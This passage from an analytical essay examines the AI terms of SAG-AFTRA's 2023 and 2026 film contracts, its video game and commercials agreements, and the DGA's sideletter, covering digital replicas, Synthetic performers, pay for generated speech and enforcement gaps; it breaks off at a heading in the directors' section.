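Under the 2023 terms, a producer did not need an actor's consent to alter footage if it stayed substantially "as scripted", but the terms did not specify which script. Suppose an actor plays a witness who saw nothing, and after filming the studio rewrites the scene so that she names the killer. The studio could have altered her face and voice to match, citing the new script. Under the 2026 revisions, only a script that the performer received by the last day they performed the scene counts. The studio might still call the change an adjustment in dialogue, an exception that the revisions do not appear to have changed.

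**Dubbing.** The union defended the 2023 exception by saying that its older agreements already allowed dubbing. But conventional dubbing replaces the actor's voice with another person's, while a replica can make the actor appear to speak fluent Korean in their own voice. The new contract requires the actor's consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for films and programs that start principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 could still be released abroad a year or more later with a replica of the actor's voice that the actor never agreed to.

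**Pay for independent replicas.** In 2023 performers could refuse but had no minimum rate to bargain from, which put the heirs of little-known actors at a disadvantage compared with stars. The minimum is now the day performer rate of $1,283, plus residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance. That is still low for a large part, since a human actor would earn at least $17,824 for four weeks on a film, and the summary describes no way to convert a replica's screen time into days.

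In its 2024 bulletin, the union conceded that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented. A studio with enough signed consents might have finished a film while its cast was on strike. The 2026 terms forbid using a replica during a strike, even with prior consent, when the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

The ban could be hard to enforce. Actors will normally be free to strike only after the contract expires, and by then the union may have lost its right to arbitrate new claims, as it had in 2023. The union may then have to enforce the ban some other way, unless the parties agreed that arbitration over this clause would continue after the contract expires.

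The union had told members that after a sale to another company, the buyer would take on the duties attached to a replica, though it admitted that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. But a buyer that had never signed the contract could have argued that it was not bound by it. Under the new rule, the original producer remains responsible after a sale unless the buyer agrees in writing to the replica rules, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and may not withhold approval unreasonably. This is one of the better clauses in the contract because it gives the seller a reason to care who the buyer is. It would protect actors less if the seller had gone bankrupt and could not pay a claim.

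**Access and security.** The 2023 agreement had no terms on storage, and the union referred worried members to state privacy laws. Producers must now limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access, use or copying. The summary doesn't mention a log of who opened the file, a date for deleting it or a duty to tell an actor whose replica has been stolen. Without those, an actor would find it hard to discover or prove a breach.

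Producers could previously scan anyone who agreed, even if they had no plans for the replica. They must now have an "articulable business reason" when they ask, though they do not have to volunteer it. This standard is easy to meet, since a producer could justify scanning every actor on every film by saying "We may need extra shots later." The rule may discourage a studio from building a library of faces for no stated purpose, and the union could use its legal right to information to ask for the reason. But an actor deciding whether to sign will often not know that the producer must have a reason.

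The new terms also bar producers from using a child's replica in nude or sexual scenes. Under the same terms, producers may not use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except where security equipment requires them.

### Consent as a condition of being hired

None of these repairs deals with the main objection to the approach, which is that if an actor has to accept a scan to get the job, the signature may show only that the actor needed the job. In 2023, members asked SAG-AFTRA whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not consent to a replica, and the union replied that "the short answer is yes".

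The union defended the terms by saying that producers had always been free to turn people down and already made scanning a condition of employment but "were less open about it". Under the new terms, actors would know about the scanning in advance and could decide whether they still wanted the work. The union also argued that it could not have banned AI outright. Federal labor law limits what a union can insist on, and a ban would not have bound companies outside the contract.

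Openness does help, because an actor who learns about a scan two days ahead is in a better position to refuse than one who learns about it on set, in costume and with a crew waiting. But notice doesn't give the actor any more bargaining power. Unlike a star, who can refuse and keep the part, Ruth would lose the job and its $231 to the next person on the list. She may not even get the two days, because a producer who books her the evening before only has to tell her then.

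Pressure also matters more for Ruth because her replica is cheaper to use. The studio has to pay Carl for each day his replica replaces, so it gains less from pressuring him to sign. Once it has scanned Ruth, it can reuse her replica in the same film without paying her for it, subject to the hiring rules. So the studio has the most reason to pressure the people who are least able to refuse.

The contract does limit what an actor can give up under that pressure. Its most useful safeguard is the ban on collecting consent for other films at the time of hiring. For background actors, the ban has no exception, even for trilogies. When the studio returns a year later for a sequel, Ruth has already been paid for the first film, so refusing no longer means losing a day's wages. She may still worry about losing future work. The minimum rates, the hiring numbers and the ban on use during strikes also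 protect her, even if she would have agreed to less.

The same logic could have applied to the first film. A producer could hire an actor and ask for consent to the replica afterward, unless the part clearly needed one, as a role with many dangerous stunts might. Requiring an "articulable business reason" would then constrain the producer, who would have to tell the actor the reason, and an arbitrator could decide whether it was good enough. Studios would probably object that they need to know before filming which actors they can replicate. That objection is fair for a stunt-heavy role but much weaker for an extra in a crowd scene.

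The contract does not stop a producer from rejecting an actor who refuses a scan, and the published summaries mention no protection against retaliation. According to Hochfeld, however, the same 2026 deal lets background actors ask "without fear of retaliation" for an intimacy coordinator, who oversees scenes with nudity or simulated sex.

### The votes in 2023 and 2026

Members' consent to the 2023 contract was not fully informed either, at least for those who voted early. Voting opened in mid-November, but the union did not release the full memorandum until November 24, a delay that World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA releases full tentative agreement, amidst growing distrust, criticism* (2023) criticized while urging actors to reject the deal. The union said the timing was customary. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) gave voters a detailed summary that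 included most of the exceptions to consent and the limit on remedies, but it omitted the footnote that exempts dangerous scenes and masked characters, which might have mattered to stunt performers. Members who waited had eleven days to study the full text before voting closed on December 5.

The 2023 deal passed with 78.33% of the vote on a turnout of about 38%. In 2026, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported 91.42% in favor on a turnout of 19.25%. Despite the higher approval rate, the share of eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The share voting no fell even more sharply, from about 8% to under 2%, so there is little sign that a large opposition abstained in protest. Many members may have been satisfied, or may have seen less at stake without a strike to settle.

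Critics of the 2026 deal objected to its length as well as its AI terms. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* noted that the union will not be able to strike over AI until 2030. The 2023 terms needed at least eight fixes after less than three years, so the new ones will probably need some too. A studio that benefits from a gap in the terms will have little reason to close it early.

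## Synthetic performers: a duty to justify replacing a human

A producer who cannot get an actor's consent to a replica, or would rather not pay for one, can generate a character who looks like nobody in particular. The term for such a character in the actors' contract was "synthetic performer" in 2023 and is now "Synthetic". Consent rules cannot govern these characters because there is nobody to ask. The actors who might have played the part have the most to lose, but if the producer never holds auditions, nobody will know who they are. The performers whose films were used to train the AI system may also have a grievance, but there could be thousands of them, and none could claim the character as their likeness.

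The contract therefore gives the union the role that an individual performer has with replicas. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over "any appropriate considerations". The producer did not have to reach an agreement, and the terms set no standard for judging the producer's reasons, so saving money would have been reason enough.

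### Tilly Norwood

In September 2025 the Dutch actor and producer Eline Van der Velden presented Tilly Norwood, a lifelike AI-generated young woman, at an industry event in Zurich and said talent agents were interested in signing the character. Her London company, Particle6, had created the character through its offshoot Xicoia. SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and had been trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. Van der Velden called the character a work of art and denied that it was meant to replace anyone.

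The union also reminded signatory producers that they would have to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer. It aimed this warning at Particle6's potential customers, since Particle6 does not appear to have signed the contract. A company that hasn't signed is free to generate actors and release films starring them. The union has leverage because the largest buyers, the studios and streaming services, have signed.

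### What counts as a Synthetic

The definition in the 2026 contract, as the Association of Talent Agents summarizes it, has six conditions, and a character must meet all of them:

1. Generative AI created it. A human figure that artists model and animate by hand falls outside the definition.
2. It fills a role for which the producer has hired no human performer. If the producer has hired an actor and then alters the performance, the replica rules apply instead.
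3. The producer intends it to give the clear impression of being a human performer, which excludes a talking dragon.
4. It does give that impression.
5. Nobody would recognize it as a particular performer. If they would, it is a replica, and the rules on replicas apply.
6. No human provides its voice.

The fourth condition could be hard to apply to a character who is famous for being artificial, such as Tilly Norwood. A producer who cast the character might argue that no viewer would mistake it for a human. An arbitrator would probably judge by what appears on screen rather than by the publicity, but the case would be harder if the film opened by announcing that its lead was AI-generated.

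The sixth condition leaves a larger gap. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) told members that a digital character voiced by a live performer is not a synthetic performer, and the 2026 definition keeps that condition. It makes sense for cartoons, where actors have always voiced drawn characters, but it also exempts a photorealistic human character with a hired voice. Suppose a part would take an actor 20 days on set, while a voice actor could record the lines in two (both figures are invented). At the day performer's minimum of $1,283, the producer would pay $2,566 to hire a union member for two days instead of 20, and would not have to justify the character to the union.

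### What a producer must justify

The 2026 rule begins with both sides acknowledging the "central role of human performance" and the effect Synthetics could have on employment. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that humans will continue to do the work the contract covers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported a commitment to use union performers "overwhelmingly". Neither version sets a number, so a studio that cast 900 humans and 100 Synthetics in a year could claim to have honored both. The principle will matter mainly in guiding an arbitrator who interprets the rest of the rule.

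Producers state that they "do not intend" to give a Synthetic a part that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the motion picture. *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (Hazelton, 2026) quotes the same wording from the union's announcement. This is an odd way to make a promise, because a studio that started using Synthetics in 2028 could say that it honestly had no such intention when it signed in 2026.

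That argument would probably fail. The terms allow the union to seek damages if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", which would make little sense if nobody could violate the central commitment. The Association of Talent Agents' summary also says that producers "must demonstrate" the added value. But the negotiators could have written "will not", and the union may have to argue in its first case that "do not intend" means the same thing.

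The producer must also show that the Synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica, since the rule allows a replica to count as human performance. This is the most demanding part of the test. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by citing scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A replica can appear in those scenes too. He saw "very little distinction" between what the two can do, so he expected the comparison to rule out many uses. A character who is artificial within the story, such as a computer-generated newsreader, would be a better candidate.

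If a Synthetic and a replica can do the same things on screen, they differ mostly in money and permission, because the actor behind a replica must be paid and can refuse. Much therefore depends on whether savings count as value to the motion picture, and according to TheWrap's sources, the contract does not define "significant additional value". If savings count, nearly every Synthetic will pass, because a producer can always say the money will go into better effects; otherwise, very few will. The union has the better argument on savings, since a test that any cheap substitute could pass would contradict the principle that comes before it.

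The producer must make its case to the union on a "strict notice and bargaining schedule", according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, which doesn't give the number of days. Crabtree-Ireland expected the process to take roughly a month, including a possible arbitration, which would be quick for a dispute over what makes a film better.

If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned in the role. An arbitrator can therefore award more than lost wages but does not have to. The summary contains no mention of a minimum, a multiplier, or a power to keep the Synthetic out of the film. A producer that failed to persuade the union could apparently use the Synthetic anyway and defend the decision afterward.

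### The payment that studios refused

Before the talks, observers expected the union to propose something simpler. A producer that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member to play the part. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios gave the writers much the same reason for refusing to set a payment for AI training licenses. The actors' union was also in a poor position to insist. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that a walkout never seemed likely.

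Advertisers had already agreed a year earlier to pay extra when a digital replica replaces a performer's in-person work. The commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, runs until March 31, 2028. Performers in commercials earn a session fee for making the ad, use fees when it runs, and holding fees while the advertiser keeps it available. If a replica gives a performance that the performer would otherwise have given in person, the producer owes 1.5 session fees for each commercial. It also owes use and holding fees as if the performer had appeared, according to the advertisers' summary, the Joint Policy Committee's *2025 JPC SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025). The producer may credit one session fee toward the use fees, so the remaining half of a session fee is a surcharge.

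When a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of the first air date, along with pension and health contributions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The producer also owes use and holding fees where a human would have earned them. For example, if the session fee were $1,000 and contributions were 19.95%, the rate for advertisers that bargain through the committee, a human would cost about $1,200 before use fees and a synthetic performer about $1,800.

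SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that the deal would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". That is roughly true when the advertiser is filming a human anyway, because it has already paid for the studio and crew. Advertisers save more by filming nobody, and the contract sets no price for doing so. The industry guide *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* explains that the producer of a commercial with only synthetic performers negotiates rates with the union. The contract's definition of a synthetic performer also has the same gap as the film contract's, because it excludes characters with a human voice, as ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) notes.

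A required payment is much easier to enforce than a test of value, because an auditor can check the payment and nobody has to decide whether the synthetic performer improved the ad. But an advertiser willing to pay can use as many synthetic performers as it likes, and the payment does not give the replaced actor a part. The film rule could prevent the replacement, provided the producer takes the risk of arbitration seriously.

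### What a Synthetic might cost a film producer

Suppose a producer needs someone to play a landlord, a supporting part with four weeks of work. The minimum pay is $17,824, or $21,745 with pension and health contributions at 22%. The producer could film an actor in the usual way, hire an actor and use a replica for most of the part, or generate a Synthetic. In this example, the actor whose replica is used gets the same four weeks' pay, and the producer notifies the union but fails to persuade it.

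Every other figure here is invented. Filming the part costs $60,000, generating it costs $25,000, and the month's delay for bargaining and arbitration costs $30,000. The producer has a 40% chance of losing the arbitration. If it loses, it must pay twice what the human would have cost, which comes to $43,490, so the expected damages are $17,396.

| Cost to the producer | Human | Replica | Synthetic |
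|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actor's pay and contributions | $21,745 | $21,745 | $0 |
| Filming or generating the part (invented) | $60,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| One month's delay (invented) | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Expected damages (from invented odds and award) | $0 | $0 | $17,396 |
| Total | $81,745 | $46,745 | $72,396 |

The replica is the cheapest option by a wide margin, and the Synthetic still costs less than filming a human. On these numbers, the rule protects the actor's pay but not the jobs of the crew who would have lit, dressed and filmed the actor. The table leaves out residuals, and including them would make the Synthetic look somewhat better.

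Which option is cheaper depends on the cost of the delay. If the producer notifies the union while the script is still in development, the month's delay may cost nothing. The Synthetic's total then falls to $42,396, which is $4,349 less than the replica. For the replica to be cheaper, the union would need either a better than 50% chance of winning or, with a 40% chance, damages of more than two and a half times the human's cost.

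The calculation also shows why it matters that damages can exceed a human's pay. If an arbitrator could award only what the actor would have cost, a producer with time to spare would have little reason not to try using a synthetic performer, because the worst outcome, apart from legal fees, would be paying for an actor it had not used.

Delay is also a weak deterrent because its cost does not grow with the number of roles. If one month of talks covered ten parts like the landlord's, the producer would avoid $217,450 in pay and contributions for the same $30,000 delay. The delay would matter more on a low-budget film. SAGindie lists a weekly minimum of $2,896 for those films, so four weeks of work would cost $14,132 with contributions, and even a $15,000 delay would wipe out the saving. A month's delay therefore protects single small parts fairly well but does much less to stop a studio from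 replacing most of a cast, which is closer to what actors fear. The union would have to rely on damages to deter that.

A producer could avoid the delay by not telling the union about the Synthetic. That would be riskier than hiding an AI-written draft from a screenwriter, because the Synthetic would be on screen and the union could ask who played the part.

### Vagueness as a deterrent and as a loophole

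Crabtree-Ireland defended the undefined test by arguing that companies are uncertain too, and "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A producer can budget for a fixed fee but not for an award of unknown size. In remarks quoted by Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, he conceded that the rule is not a complete ban but called it "a very strong disincentive". RedShark News (2026) reported that union leaders expected it to limit synthetic performers to a few edge cases. A precise definition might have worked less well, because producers could have designed each request to meet it.

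Relying on uncertainty is risky because the first arbitration may remove it. A studio could wait for a sympathetic case, such as an android played by a Synthetic, and win on broad grounds. It could then cite the award when it wanted to replace an actor playing a landlord. Another arbitrator might not have to follow that decision but could find it persuasive. The union could not strike for better wording until 2030. An arbitrator may also hesitate to tell a director that a character adds nothing to the film.

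Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, saw the rule as a way for the two sides to work through real projects and write something more concrete next time if needed. That is reasonable, but it would have helped in the meantime to add a minimum award and a sentence saying that cost savings do not count as value. Studios that do not intend to use Synthetics would have given up very little by agreeing to both.

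No notice or arbitration under the 2026 rule appears to have become public. There could have been several, since the rule is only five months old, producers send their notices to the union, and arbitration is private. The Medium's newsletter essay *Hollywood Just Drew a Line in the Sand on AI Actors* (2026) argues that the real test will be whether anyone ever enforces the arbitration clause, but nobody would need to enforce it if the rule deterred every studio. A better sign of failure would be Synthetics appearing in studio films without the union having objected.

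### Productions outside the contract

The Medium also argues that the deal puts Hollywood at a disadvantage against film industries with no comparable rules, especially India's. Its main example is *Raanjhanaa*, a 2013 hit that a studio re-cut with AI over the lead actor's public objection. The new version sold 35% of the available Tamil-language tickets in its month of release. This is weak evidence about synthetic performers, because the studio altered an existing film with human actors, and ticket sales alone do not show that the new version made money. The general point is stronger, because the contract makes Synthetics more expensive for the companies that signed it but not for their competitors.

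Coverage can be limited even among signatories. Micro-dramas, short serials made for vertical viewing on a phone, currently fall under a side agreement that leaves pay negotiable and omits some of the usual terms. If a studio begins making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss new terms. If those talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for performers negotiating their own deals. Synthetics seem more likely to appear in these cheap, quickly made serials than in a $150 million film, and negotiating advice would not help an actor the producer never planned to hire.

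## Video game and voice performers: consent and reporting for generated speech

An actor can check how a film used her replica by watching it, but a video game may have no finished script to check. If a developer connects a language model to a copy of her voice, the character can answer whatever a player says, in lines that nobody wrote or heard before the game went on sale. Because neither the actor nor the developer can approve each line beforehand, she can agree only to a general description of the character and then rely on the developer to keep the system within it.

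Even conventional games are hard to check, because they can contain hundreds of hours of play and developers often hire actors under a code name for the project. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), a clause-by-clause chart for members, reports that employers claimed to lose track of performances during development, except for voices and the acting in cinematics (the scripted scenes between stretches of play).

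### The strike of 2024 and 2025

Game performers work under the Interactive Media Agreement, a separate SAG-AFTRA contract with companies that include Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and Disney. The previous version was due to expire in November 2022, but the two sides extended it month by month while they negotiated. The union called a strike on July 26, 2024. During the strike, members could still work for companies that signed an interim agreement containing the union's AI terms, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). The union suspended the strike in June 2025, after almost 11 months, and members ratified the new contract on July 9 by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to Comics Beat's *Video Game Industry Actors Pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). The new contract runs until October 31, 2028.

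Much of the AI dispute was over which performers the rules would cover. In a March 2025 chart, SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that employers did not consider movement performers' work to be "performance". These performers act out how a soldier falls or a monster walks while sensors record them. Employers also wanted to cover only replicas that matched one performer to one character. A developer that blended three actors' voices might have owed nothing to any of them, and the union said that developers almost always blend movement. The chart was a bargaining document, so employers might have described their position more favorably.

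Employers first offered to protect only new performances, but by May they were willing to cover anything recorded under the contract, whatever its date. Movement performers gained less. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's account of the final text, describes visual replicas as covering new scripted cinematic content, which leaves out most of what players see while they are playing. The output must also be "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, a phrase the contract does not clearly define, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025). Few players could identify a performer by movement, though they may well recognize a voice.

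### What a performer agrees to

As in film, a performer must give separate written consent to a "reasonably specific description" of how the company will use the replica. The company must also disclose facts that game developers tend to keep secret, including the genre, the size of the role, whether the performer is reprising an earlier part, and whether the content is sexual or violent or includes slurs. According to Slator, consent lapses automatically if the use no longer matches the description. A developer could weaken this rule by writing a broad description, such as "a shopkeeper who talks to players", which would cover anything the shopkeeper said.

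Like the film contract, the video game contract bans companies from collecting consent for other projects when they hire a performer, but it makes an exception for projects within a franchise. The two sides had still not defined "franchise" in May. A company may also use a replica without consent for pre-production work, such as placeholder dialogue, on a franchise for which the performer has already been hired. The union had opposed this, partly because a company could use the placeholder voice during a strike.

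The contract has looser rules for independently created replicas, which a company makes from recordings outside the contract, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into a generative AI tool. Performers negotiate their own pay for these replicas, with no minimum except for speech generated in real time. A company needs no consent if it gets the replica from a third party that the performer has authorized. The union objected that employers wanted the definition to cover only prompts containing the performer's name. A developer might get the same voice by typing the name of a famous character. The final definition, as Davis+Gilbert describe it, does not appear to cover that.

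The company must separately tell the performer whether the replica will generate dialogue during play, and she can refuse. If she agrees, her consent covers a system rather than a script. Suppose the company promised no profanity in its description of the character, and a player coaxed the character into swearing. The performer could argue that the use no longer matched what she had signed, and the company could reply that its description was accurate and the player was to blame. The accounts of the contract give no rule for settling this dispute. A better clause would list the subjects the character must avoid and require the company to switch off the voice after any failure until it had fixed the problem.

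### Counting pay when nobody records

Pay for voice work normally depends on recording sessions, but a replica can generate speech without one. The contract therefore requires the company to pay one session fee for every 300 lines generated. A line means an average of ten words of dialogue or a single sound, such as a grunt.

Suppose Nadia voices a ship's engineer and records her part in two four-hour sessions in December 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table* lists a fee of $1,102 for such a session in 2025, and two raises of 3% have since brought it to about $1,169, so she earns $2,338. With her consent, the developer then builds a replica from the recordings and generates 9,000 words for extra missions. At ten words a line, that is 900 lines, for which she earns another three session fees, or $3,507. The developer also owes benefit contributions of 17.5%.

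This amounts to a pay-parity rule, provided that Nadia would have recorded about 300 lines in a session.

Real-time speech has a flat price instead. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reported a minimum of 7.5 times the session fee, which is about $8,768 for Nadia.

| How the developer produces the engineer's extra lines | Session fees owed | Nadia's minimum pay |
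|---|---:|---:|
| Replica generates 900 lines before release | 3 | $3,507 |
| Replica generates 9,000 lines before release | 30 | $35,070 |
| Replica generates unlimited lines during play | 7.5 | $8,768 |

Whether $8,768 is a fair price depends on the role. It is better compared with what Nadia would have earned from sessions on a scripted version of the part than divided by the number of lines players hear. If a million players each heard 20 lines from the engineer, she would earn about 0.04 cents a line, but no developer would have hired her to record 20 million lines. According to the union's May chart, most performers work fewer than about seven sessions on a game, so $8,768, or 7.5 session fees, would be more than most of them now earn. Leads can work 40 sessions, which would come to $46,760, so the minimum is low for them.

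A flat price for real-time speech has a flaw that SAG-AFTRA had already found in a different proposal. Employers wanted to be able to pay six times the minimum for three years of unlimited use of a replica. The union replied that a company would offer this deal only when it expected to need more than six sessions' worth of material, so performers with large parts would lose out and the rest would never be offered it.

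It also gives the developer a financial reason to choose the speech that is hardest to oversee. Above 2,250 lines, generating speech during play costs less in fees than generating it beforehand, when someone could still listen to it. The contract defines real-time generation as producing dialogue that was "not pre-generated". A developer could therefore write a fixed script of 9,000 lines, have the replica voice each one only when a player reached it, and argue that it owed $8,768 rather than $35,070. An arbitrator might call that evasion, and the computing costs would reduce the saving. The contract could have prevented this by setting a minimum of 7.5 fees or the ordinary line rate for everything in the script, whichever was higher.

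### Replicas during a strike

Performers can suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, a right that film actors did not win until 2026. Employers had wanted performers to repay part of their fees before suspending consent. The union objected that its members would have to pay to avoid breaking their own strike. Published accounts of the final deal mention no repayment.

The right does not extend to a replica that a developer has already built into a game for real-time speech. Nadia could be on a picket line while her engineer went on producing new dialogue for players. The union accepted this because switching the feature off might be too difficult and expensive for employers. It would also be hard on players who had bought the game. But real-time speech is new material in the ordinary sense, and a voice actors' strike will interrupt less of it as more games use the feature.

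### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, during the strike, the online game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in a voice modeled on James Earl Jones's. Jones had died the previous year. On May 19 the union filed an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of *Fortnite*'s owner, Epic Games. The union alleged that Llama had changed terms of employment by using AI-generated voices "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain", according to AP's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI*.

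Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* explains that before his death, Jones signed a deal letting Respeecher, an AI voice company, use his archived recordings, so nobody was accusing Epic of stealing the voice. In its statement on the charge, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control such replicas. Its complaint concerned the other actors who had imitated Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in earlier games. Jones and his estate could permit the use of his voice, but they could not waive the union's right to bargain over work those actors might otherwise have done. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), an analysis from a law firm that represents employers, likewise found that the dispute was about process rather than the technology.

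It is unclear how the charge ended, but the NLRB does not appear to have ruled on it. A ruling might have shown when an employer must bargain before replacing performers with AI.

The contract ratified two months later would probably not have helped the imitators either. A replica built from Jones's film recordings would normally count as independently created, and if a company he had authorized supplied it, the developer would need no further consent. The minimum payment for real-time speech would go to his estate. The language the two sides had agreed on by May acknowledged the importance of human performance but set no condition on replacing it with AI that doesn't copy any performer. The 2026 film contract at least requires a producer to argue that a synthetic performer adds value.

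The technology has since spread to people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds. In April 2026 Epic introduced a feature called Conversations, which lets them add talking AI characters using language models such as Google's Gemini and voices from the company ElevenLabs. Many of these builders have probably never signed a union contract, and a stock voice that resembles no particular actor would not trigger the replica rules anyway.

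### Agreements with voice companies, and the cartoon contracts

SAG-AFTRA has also made voluntary agreements with companies that copy voices and license them to others. In January 2024 it signed one with Replica Studios, which served game developers. Game Developer reported that the deal was a one-year experiment under which Replica had to delete a voice once the project or contract ended. The deal also limited the use of recordings for training to three years and required payment for it. In August 2024 SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Narrativ that covers replicas in audio advertisements. The published text requires Narrativ to obtain the performer's informed consent for every brand that wants the voice (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). Consent for each use is practical for a 30-second ad but impossible for a character that talks all day.

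There is little public evidence that many performers or clients have used these agreements. Replica had worked with several game studios, including Crytek and Hangar 13, but that shows demand for its voices rather than for the union's terms. A developer that dislikes the terms can buy voices from a company that has not signed an agreement.

Voice actors in cartoons are in a more familiar position because every line exists before the program airs. Their television contract first gained AI terms in 2024. The 2026 contract adds the improvements from that year's live-action deal and keeps some terms designed for animation, as Lang (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. It also raises wages by 3% in each of its four years. Members ratified it, along with a companion contract for basic cable, in a vote that closed on October 29, 2026, according to *SAG-AFTRA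 Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

### What a usage report can reveal

The game contract has one oversight tool that the film contract lacks. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must give each performer whose replica it used a report listing the characters involved and explaining how it calculated the pay. In May, the union had asked that the report also describe what the company had those characters do and state both the amount of material and the payment, because performers could not tell from the payment alone how much material it covered. The final terms, as Frankfurt Kurnit summarize them, do not require an account of what the characters did.

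Nadia's report might read "Ship's engineer, 900 lines, three session fees". She could check the arithmetic, but to check the line count she would have to play every branch of the game and work out which lines she had recorded and which the replica had produced. If the true count were 1,800, the developer would owe her another $3,507, and she could not tell that from the report.

The report could still catch honest mistakes, which may be the most common kind of breach. One team at a large developer might use Nadia's replica for a second character without knowing that her consent covered only the engineer. The second character would appear in the report, and she could object. The union told members it plans to use the reports to find breaches, and comparing reports from hundreds of performers might reveal patterns that no individual would notice. A company that wanted to hide a breach would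 also have to put a false statement in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing.

But a performer hears only about uses the company recorded and classified as a replica. If a developer blends Nadia's voice with two others and decides that the result is not identifiable as her, it will send no report, and she will have no way to tell whether her voice was blended or no replica was used. Requiring companies to tell every performer in writing when they have not made a replica would take almost no effort and would give the union a statement it could check.

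The timing of the report is another weakness. Online games add material for years, but the published accounts describe a single report tied to the release. A developer that generated another 3,000 lines in the second year would still owe Nadia ten session fees, but she might never learn about them.

For real-time speech, the report is nearly useless as a check on content. The price does not depend on the number of lines, so the pay calculation would read only "7.5 session fees". The report would not show that Nadia's engineer had spent a month insulting players, and she would be more likely to find out from a clip on social media.

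Some of the union's other agreements go further. Under the Replica deal, if a claim arose, the company had to give the union any information the union needed to verify a client's compliance. The company also had to make reasonable efforts to develop a way to track each voice, according to NAVA's *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), notes from the National Association of Voice Actors. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive* tells performers in independent games that their employers must cooperate with the union in determining how they used a replica. On large games the union can use its legal right to information, but that helps only if the records exist. Performers would have a real check if developers had to log generated speech and let the union inspect a random sample, with players' personal details removed. Many developers would probably keep such logs anyway to deal with complaints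 from players.

By May 2025 the two sides had also agreed on how to settle disputes. The parties must choose an arbitrator from a list of people with relevant expertise within 15 days of a demand for arbitration. The expertise should help, since a specialist will know which files to ask the developer for. As in film, though, the arbitrator can award only money, so if the engineer says things that Nadia never agreed to, she may be paid, but the character can keep saying them.

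## Directors, crews and animators: keeping a person in charge

A film director is normally present while the work is done, unlike a game performer, who must consent before a system generates speech in her voice and may learn only later what was generated. The directors' contract relies on that presence. It lets directors keep the same powers whatever technology the studio chooses, but sets no price on AI and does not require permission for each use.

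The Directors Guild of America (DGA) is a union representing more than 19,500 directors and members of their teams, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. These teams include assistant directors, who organize the shooting day, and unit production managers, who run a production's budget and logistics.

### What the directors won in 2023

The DGA's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) sets out its AI terms in a sideletter, a supplement to the main contract. The studios agreed that the duties they customarily assign to DGA members must go to a person the contract covers, and that generative AI is not a person. They also agreed to consult the employee on any decision to use generative AI "in connection with creative elements."

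The sideletter requires only that studios assign members' duties to a person. This is narrower than the DGA's (2026) description of the promise, which is that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". The sideletter also sets rules for employees who use AI themselves. If an assistant director had a language model draft the shooting schedule and then corrected the draft, the studio would still have kept its promise. If that let one assistant director do the work of two, the sideletter would not stop the studio from hiring only one, though staffing rules elsewhere in the contract might.

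The promise to consult favors the studio. A studio can reject an employee's use of AI if it might weaken the studio's copyright, but an employee can only object to the studio's use. Some members noticed this before the vote. TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported objections to the phrase "without consultation" in the union's summary, which implied that a studio could use AI as long as it consulted first. Others argued that the language did too little to protect directors' artistic control, according to TheWrap's *DGA Members Vote to Ratify New Contract With 87% Approval*. Turnout was 41%, which the DGA (2023) said was its highest ever for a ratification vote.

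### Who has the last word

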